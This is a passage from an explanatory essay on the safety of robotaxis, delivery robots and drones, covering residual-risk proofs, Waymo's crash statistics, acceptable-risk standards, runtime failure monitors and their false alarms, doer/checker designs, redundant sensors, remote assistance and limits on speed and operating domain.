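In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose combining simulation with mathematical proof. They think it is impractical to prove that a complex robot is safe in every situation, so they argue that engineers should instead prove that its residual risk, meaning its overall failure rate, is below a threshold that society accepts. Their example thresholds are one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects.

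They first separate out the situations in which engineers can formally prove that the robot is safe. For the rest, it is enough to show that

simulated failure rate + sampling error + robot error + world error < θ

Sampling error comes from running a limited number of simulations. Robot error is how much the failure rate changes because the simulated robot differs from the real one, and world error is how much it changes because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. Suppose the threshold is one event per million hours. If the simulated rate is 0.2 per million hours and the three errors are at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is at most 0.8 and the robot passes.

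The proposal specifies what a company would have to show, and a robot that sometimes fails could still pass. But He and colleagues offer a research plan, not a worked proof for a real robot. They say that the world error, which includes every danger the simulator leaves out, is hard to calculate. If missing features such as billboards cause one catastrophic event per million hours, the world error is at least that large, however many simulations the company runs.

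To limit the danger from missing features, the company needs evidence from the real world. If it only waits for accidents, the rule of three again requires 3 million hours without one. Like near misses, the missing features are more common than the accidents they cause, so the company can get by with fewer hours if it searches its recordings for them.

### The robotaxi record

Waymo has the most informative record of any robotaxi company. According to Zipper, by January 2026 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver and had been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this was more deaths per mile than the American average of one per 80 million miles.

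Two events are too few to support a conclusion in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. For Waymo, that means a rate anywhere from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The true rate could therefore be more than four times the national average or less than a sixth of it. Raifman agrees that Waymo has not driven far enough for a clear conclusion, and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agrees when it comes to fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will need around 2 billion miles. At Waymo's autumn 2025 pace of two million miles a week, this would take about 18 more years, or less if the fleet grows.

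Crashes with serious injuries are more common, so their rate can be estimated sooner. Victor told Zipper that Waymo had achieved "more than a ten-fold reduction" in crashes that cause serious injury or death in the cities where it operates. The article gives no confidence interval for this. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 30 such crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had three. The 95% interval would run from 71% to 98% fewer crashes, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

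The comparison could still be misleading. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, points out that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. He also questions whether it is fair to combine several versions of the software into one record. Koopman adds that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to injure.

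In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman also objects to comparing new robotaxis full of safety features with an average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Liu wants independent researchers to have the raw data. Waymo replies that it already publishes data on crashes and locations.

### Fewer injuries, with some failures remaining

Robotaxis can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still have dangerous failures that nobody has removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause 30 serious crashes over some distance, 27 of them involving alcohol, tiredness or distraction. Over the same distance, robotaxis avoid those 27, still have the other three, and cause two new ones by failing to recognise something any sober driver would have seen. They have 83% fewer crashes, five instead of 30, but the people hurt in two of those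 five would have been safe with a human driver.

Something like this may already be happening. Liu says that when a driverless car disengages or has an accident, the situation is one that people find routine in about 95% of cases. A good average is therefore compatible with the claim that data cannot eliminate catastrophic failures. It also does little to help a company find the remaining failures, because it does not identify their causes.

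### How much risk is acceptable

Some argue that driverless vehicles are safe enough once they cause less harm on average than human drivers, a condition engineers call positive risk balance. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who calls it a public health imperative to expand their use quickly, since more than 39,000 Americans died in crashes in a year. He compares this to ending a medical trial early because the treatment works too well to withhold. On this view, waiting for the last rare failures to disappear would cause more deaths than the failures themselves.

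The same article quotes someone who helped write *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the trials of driverless cars. This reply is weak because doctors judge a trial by comparing deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group. A better objection is that pedestrians who share the road with a robotaxi, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

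Car makers also use a different criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that in practice engineers list the hazards and reduce each one to a reasonable level. The main standard for this does not explicitly require them to add up the total risk. In Koopman's example, a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old might have no specific defect to correct, yet could make the roads more dangerous if it replaced most drivers.

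Koopman thinks a vehicle should meet both standards and several others. It should obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver does, and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. Doing very well on one standard does not make up for failing another. He imagines driverless cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public would not accept this.

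There is some evidence that harm could fall unevenly. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen note that the district also has one of the highest numbers of emergency calls in the country, which probably explains part of the concentration. They also note that nobody definitively showed that the incidents had harmed anyone.

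Requiring every condition at once can lead to more deaths. If driverless cars saved 30,000 lives a year, keeping them all off the road for a year to fix a failure that kills 100 people would cause far more deaths than it prevented. A company could instead keep the cars away from the places where the failure occurs until it is fixed. Koopman accepts that saving lives overall is good, but would start with a system that meets the other conditions, even if it saves somewhat fewer lives. Much of his case concerns what the public will tolerate, which does not settle what it should tolerate. The fairness argument is stronger, because a pedestrian whose risk rises may get nothing in return.

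For a delivery robot, even the comparison with people is unclear, because it depends on what the robot replaces. A robot that replaces a courier in a van could easily cause less harm per delivery. But if it replaces a customer's walk to the shop, almost any danger it poses to other people on the pavement is new. If cheap delivery leads people to order more often, total injuries could rise even while each trip becomes safer.

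## Limiting the harm from situations nobody foresaw

A company that can't remove a failure, and can't yet show that it is rare, can still limit the damage. Several measures do this even if the training data contains no recording of the dangerous situation. Some are meant to detect unreliable perception while the robot is working. Others reduce the harm when perception is wrong. In the notation r = Σ pᵢqᵢsᵢ, most of these measures reduce pᵢ or sᵢ and leave qᵢ (the chance that perception fails) unchanged.

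### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution score measures how much an input differs from the training data. One way to compute it is to take the list of numbers a neural network uses internally to represent an image and measure its distance to the nearest such list from the training set. Another way is random network distillation. Engineers fill one network with random values and freeze it, then train a second network to reproduce its outputs on the training data. The two networks' outputs match closely on similar inputs and tend to differ on others, so the size of the difference can serve as the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot raises an alarm.

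The perception model's own confidence is a poor substitute. Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

But the model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should instead detect the model's errors, and that an ideal monitor would reject exactly the inputs the model gets wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, points out that even the best vision models make mistakes on data from the same distribution as their training data, and a novelty score gives no warning of these. The model's errors also change whenever the company retrains it, so the company has to update the monitor too.

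A monitor can check a model's internal representations for signs that an answer may be unreliable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how a runway image can look normal and produce a confident answer even though the network's internal representation lacks the features its answers normally depend on. The proposed monitor discards the answer if those features are absent.

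Even a perfect list of perception errors would not show when the robot is in danger. A drone, for example, can tolerate an occasional missed detection but not a long run of them, so Sinha and colleagues want monitors to judge the competence of the whole system. A failure predictor therefore tries to forecast how the robot's whole attempt at a task will end.

### Failure predictors since 2022

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a failure predictor for a small drone that used depth images to fly between obstacles. The drone needed half a second to stop, so a useful warning had to come at least that early. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which calculates an upper limit on a model's error rate in new cases from its training error rate and a penalty that shrinks as the training set grows. With 20,000 simulated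 obstacle courses, they could guarantee with high probability that the predictor would be wrong on at most 12.8% of new courses. In further simulations, it was wrong on 10.1%.

They then flew 30 real trials, half of them on courses with hidden obstacles. Without the predictor, the drone would have crashed in 11. The predictor gave a warning in all 11, and also in 3 of the 19 safe flights. This is a good result, although 11 crashes are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 24%.

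The guarantee covers new courses only if the same random process generates them, so it doesn't cover a glass wall or anything else that process never produces. The drone also crashed in 25% of ordinary simulated courses and 51% of those with hidden obstacles, so there were many failures to learn from.

Farid and colleagues use a small example to show that a predictor can miss every failure when failures are less common than successes. Let o be an observation and ε a disturbance that the robot can't observe, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The robot fails if o + ε is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. For any given o, however, failure is never more likely than success, so a predictor that minimises total mistakes will always predict success, even with infinite data. Giving missed failures more weight solves this problem, but the predictor still needs enough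 failures to learn from. If it needed 1,000, and they occurred once per million hours, the company would have to wait a billion hours.

More recent predictors avoid this requirement by learning only from successful runs. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combined two signals: how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, and how widely its proposed movements vary when the model generates many of them for the same observation. They tested the combination on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope, after changing the objects or their positions to cause failures.

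| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Stricter | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals are high | Looser | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal is high | Stricter | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal is high | Looser | 100% | 95% |

Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using conformal prediction. In the simplest version, engineers record the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and set the threshold above, say, 90% of those scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most about a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. The method gives no similar guarantee about missed failures, because that would require examples of failures. The guarantee about false alarms does not apply to the looser thresholds in the table.

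*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that such guarantees don't strictly hold in deployment, because successive readings depend on each other and conditions drift as sensors wear and surroundings change. One remedy is to set the threshold with more varied data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, and averaged it over many thresholds. With one robot model on a real arm, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But about 58% of the test runs failed, so a monitor that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73. With a second model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, while always predicting failure would have scored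 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may still do badly under changes their added runs don't include.

A monitor can also keep adjusting its alarm threshold during operation. The one in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful simulated runs, but in 19% to 37% when several conditions drifted together. It adjusted the threshold only after successful runs. In one set of tests, adjusting it after failures as well reduced the share of failures it caught from 94% to 29%, presumably because the high scores from failed runs came to count as normal.

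The results for driving are no better. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested whether monitors could detect when a planner's intended path would have led to a collision, using recorded drives. At one false alarm every two minutes, the best monitor caught 34% to 54% of these cases, depending on the planner. The monitors in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compare a driving model's written reasoning with the path it plans. Even the better versions raised alarms on 18 to 38 of 91 safe plans. This approach is also poorly suited to detecting perception failures, because if the model never detects a pedestrian, its reasoning and path can still agree.

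### Six hundred false alarms for each real one

Nearly all these tests contain many failures, whereas a robot in service rarely meets a dangerous new situation. Suppose it meets one every 10,000 hours, and a monitor checks for new situations once a minute, or 600,000 times in that period. Even if the monitor always catches the dangerous situation and has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per check, it raises about 600 false alarms for each real one.

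Each robot would raise a false alarm about every 17 hours of operation. The delivery fleet in the invented example, with 10,000 robots working 10 hours a day, would raise 6,000 false alarms a day and 10 real ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000 checks for half of all alarms to be real.

Requiring an alarm to persist before it counts reduces false alarms. In *LSRE* (2025), a monitor for simulated driving wrongly flagged 8.29% of images during 30 minutes of normal traffic. Filtering the alarms over time reduced this to 0.98%, or from about two and a half minutes of false alarms to 18 seconds. Such a filter usually delays real warnings.

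The effect of 600 false alarms depends on how the robot responds to them. If it slows down for ten seconds each time, it loses only 100 minutes in 10,000 hours. If it brakes hard, it could cause accidents. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives the example of a car that suddenly brakes on a clear motorway. Suppose one dangerous novelty in 50 would otherwise end in a catastrophic event, as in the earlier invented figures for missed people. A monitor that catches every dangerous novelty then prevents 0.02 catastrophic events per 10,000 hours. If one false alarm in 30,000 led to such an event, the monitor would cause as many as it prevented.

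False alarms are common enough to measure. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but that shows with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below 3.6% of normal scenarios. By the rule of three, a company could confirm a rate below 1 in 600,000 checks with about 30,000 hours of normal operation without a false alarm, if the checks were independent. Confirming how many dangerous new situations the monitor misses would take much longer, because the company would have to wait for them to occur.

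### A simple checker for a complicated planner

Another approach leaves the learned system unchanged and limits what it can make the robot do. Koopman calls this a doer/checker pair. The doer plans the robot's movements and may use machine learning. The checker is a short, conventional program that compares each planned movement with a safe envelope, a set of conditions under which the robot can't cause harm. If the robot is about to leave the envelope, the checker takes over and, for example, applies the brakes. To keep the rules simple, engineers can define the envelope cautiously, leaving out some safe movements. Only the checker then needs the most demanding verification.

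For the delivery robot, the main rule might be that it must always be able to stop in the free space ahead:

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking deceleration) < free distance

A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, travels 1.05 metres before it stops. Engineers can check line by line a program that calculates this stopping distance, and it works for any kind of obstacle.

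The checker's weak point is the free distance. If that distance comes from the same perception system the planner uses, and the system has marked a person's location as empty, the checker will approve a movement that hits the person. Koopman's 2018 slides show only question marks for how to validate machine learning, though they list a validation method for each of the other parts of an autonomous vehicle's software.

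Giving the checker its own sensor solves part of the problem. An ultrasonic sensor can measure the distance to an obstacle without identifying it, and a bumper can register contact. But many rules require the checker to interpret what it senses. To enforce a rule against crossing on red, the checker has to read the signal, so it needs its own perception system, which will have edge cases too. The road directly ahead of the robot in Tallinn may well have been clear, in which case a distance rule would not have kept it off the crossing.

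Engineers can also state how wrong perception may be before the envelope stops being safe. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use recorded runs to estimate a range for a vision system's error rates. They then calculate the highest probability of an unsafe outcome for any rates in that range. When the system moves to a new environment, they use runs from there to estimate the probability that its error rates are still within the range, so engineers can tell when that maximum may no longer hold. They have tried this only on two toy problems, one of them a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The method also requires data from the new environment, so engineers can use it to detect problems with a new city but not to anticipate a situation that occurs there once in ten years.

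### Sensors that miss the same things

Two sensing channels can be far more reliable than one. If a camera system and a radar system each miss a person in 1 encounter in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the person in 1 encounter in a million.

Independence is a strong assumption. Let p be each channel's miss rate and c the share of misses that have a cause common to both. Then

joint miss rate = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

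With p = 1 in 1,000 and c = 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 1 in a million, so the joint rate is about 51 in a million. That is about fifty times the rate with independent channels. Over the delivery fleet's 750 million encounters, it means about 38,000 joint misses instead of 750.

The first term also limits what further engineering can achieve. Making both channels ten times as reliable would reduce the joint miss rate by a factor of 100 if they were independent, but here the factor is only about ten. A third channel vulnerable to the same common causes would hardly help.

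To lower c, engineers have to find out which causes of failure the channels share. Fog can affect a camera and a lidar at once, and mud or a knock can disable sensors mounted side by side. Two different sensors may depend on models trained on the same recordings with the same labels. Neither a camera nor a lidar can detect a person hidden behind a parked van. A mechanical switch, like those under Amazon's earlier drone, shares few of these causes with a lidar.

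The benefit also depends on how the software combines the channels. If the robot brakes when either channel detects a person, it misses only the people both miss, but it brakes for every false alarm from either. If it brakes only when the two agree, it brakes for fewer false alarms but misses anyone that either channel misses, about 1 person in 500, which is nearly double the miss rate with one sensor.

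### Asking a person for help

Robots can also hand unfamiliar situations to people, who are better at improvising. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not currently viable without remote assistants, except within very narrow limits. He thinks safety with remote assistants depends on four conditions.

1. The robot knows when to ask. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases, and a robot that has misread a signal with high confidence will not request help.
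2. The assistant understands the scene. A live picture may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit by the car, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant has enough time and control to act. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company rules may forbid moving the vehicle remotely.
4. The assistant rarely makes mistakes. The computer can't be expected to correct a wrong answer about the colour of a traffic light, just as the Waymo car in Austin did not correct the assistant who told it that a school bus had no active signals.

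The third condition rules out help in an emergency, because a car at 35 miles per hour travels more than 300 metres in 20 seconds. Remote assistance is therefore useful mainly to a robot that has already stopped somewhere safe or can slow down well before it reaches the problem.

The first condition brings back the problem of false alarms. If the delivery robots ask for help at every alarm and each request takes a minute, the 6,000 false alarms a day will keep ten assistants busy throughout the working day. If the robots asked less often, fewer assistants would be needed, but more dangerous situations would go unreported.

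Many robots may also ask for help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. Koopman says companies should also plan for hurricanes and earthquakes. Novelty monitors make such surges worse, because one unfamiliar change can trigger them in every robot in a city. On the first snowy morning, the false-alarm rate might rise from 0.1% to 2% per check. The fleet would then make 200 requests a minute, but ten assistants can answer only ten a minute. If each robot stopped until it got an answer, about two-thirds of the fleet would be stuck within an hour. A company can reduce this risk by giving one answer to all the robots with the same question, or by calling the robots in before the snow arrives.

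### Slower, lighter and in fewer places

Some measures, such as limiting a robot's speed, reduce harm even when neither the robot nor a person notices that something is wrong. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½ × mass × speed². With invented but plausible figures, a 40-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has 45 joules, while a two-tonne car at 15 metres a second has 225,000 joules, or 5,000 times as much. Halving a robot's speed reduces its kinetic energy and braking distance to a quarter and gives people twice as long to step aside.

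These limits apply even in situations nobody has thought of, but they don't cover every way a robot can do harm. In Tallinn, passengers fell because the bus braked, and a lighter robot on the crossing would probably have made the driver brake just as hard. A slower robot can also spend longer exposed to traffic. It takes 8 seconds to cross a 12-metre road at 1.5 metres a second and 16 seconds at half that speed. In a kitchen, a slow, light robot arm can still knock over a pan of hot oil.

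Narrowing the operating domain removes some situations altogether. A company that keeps its robots off roads with tram tracks also avoids the tram accidents it failed to imagine. If 5% of deliveries involved crossings after dark, and those crossings accounted for half of the expected harm, giving up those deliveries would halve the harm. But the company needs evidence of which situations are most dangerous, and that will probably have to come from near misses.

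The robot also has to detect when it is about to leave its operating domain. It can use a map to avoid tram tracks, but fog can form during a delivery, so the robot has to monitor visibility as it travels.

A robot can restrict where it operates as it gains experience. In Rabiee and colleagues' system, the robot's map stores a probability of failure for each stretch of path. Each time the robot travels a stretch, it updates that probability using its camera recordings and any intervention. It then chooses the route with the lowest expected travel time, including time spent recovering from failures. Because the system learns what difficult scenes look like as well as where they are, it can avoid some trouble in a building it has never visited. It learned from errors that a better depth camera could reveal, so an object that both cameras miss would not make a path look risky.

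Each of these limits reduces the harm a perception failure can cause but also makes the robot less useful. A company under pressure to deliver more parcels therefore has a reason to relax the limits a little every year.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these safeguards end with the robot stopping, which is usually sensible on a pavement but may be the worst response on a railway crossing. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) similarly notes that a self-driving car on a motorway can't pause its perception until the images look familiar again. However, the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco should have stayed still.

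With the figures above, an alarm has a 1 in 601 chance of being real, and one real danger in 50 ends in a catastrophic event, so driving on carries a risk of about 1 in 30,000. If stopping on the rails carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a collision with a train, the robot should keep going.

It is better for the robot to make the decision before it reaches the rails. It can wait in front of them until the far side is clear and no alarm is active, then cross without stopping unless something is directly in its way. This moves the stop to a safe place, although it doesn't help if the danger appears after the robot has set off.

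A drone has no such place in the air, because it can hover only until its battery runs low. Sinha and colleagues warn that an emergency landing with limited sensing could put it on a busy road. A company can choose landing sites along each route in advance and make sure the drone always has enough charge to reach one, but the drone still needs to know its position and height to land there. A fallback that used the same altitude readings would also have failed for the two Amazon drones that crashed in Oregon.
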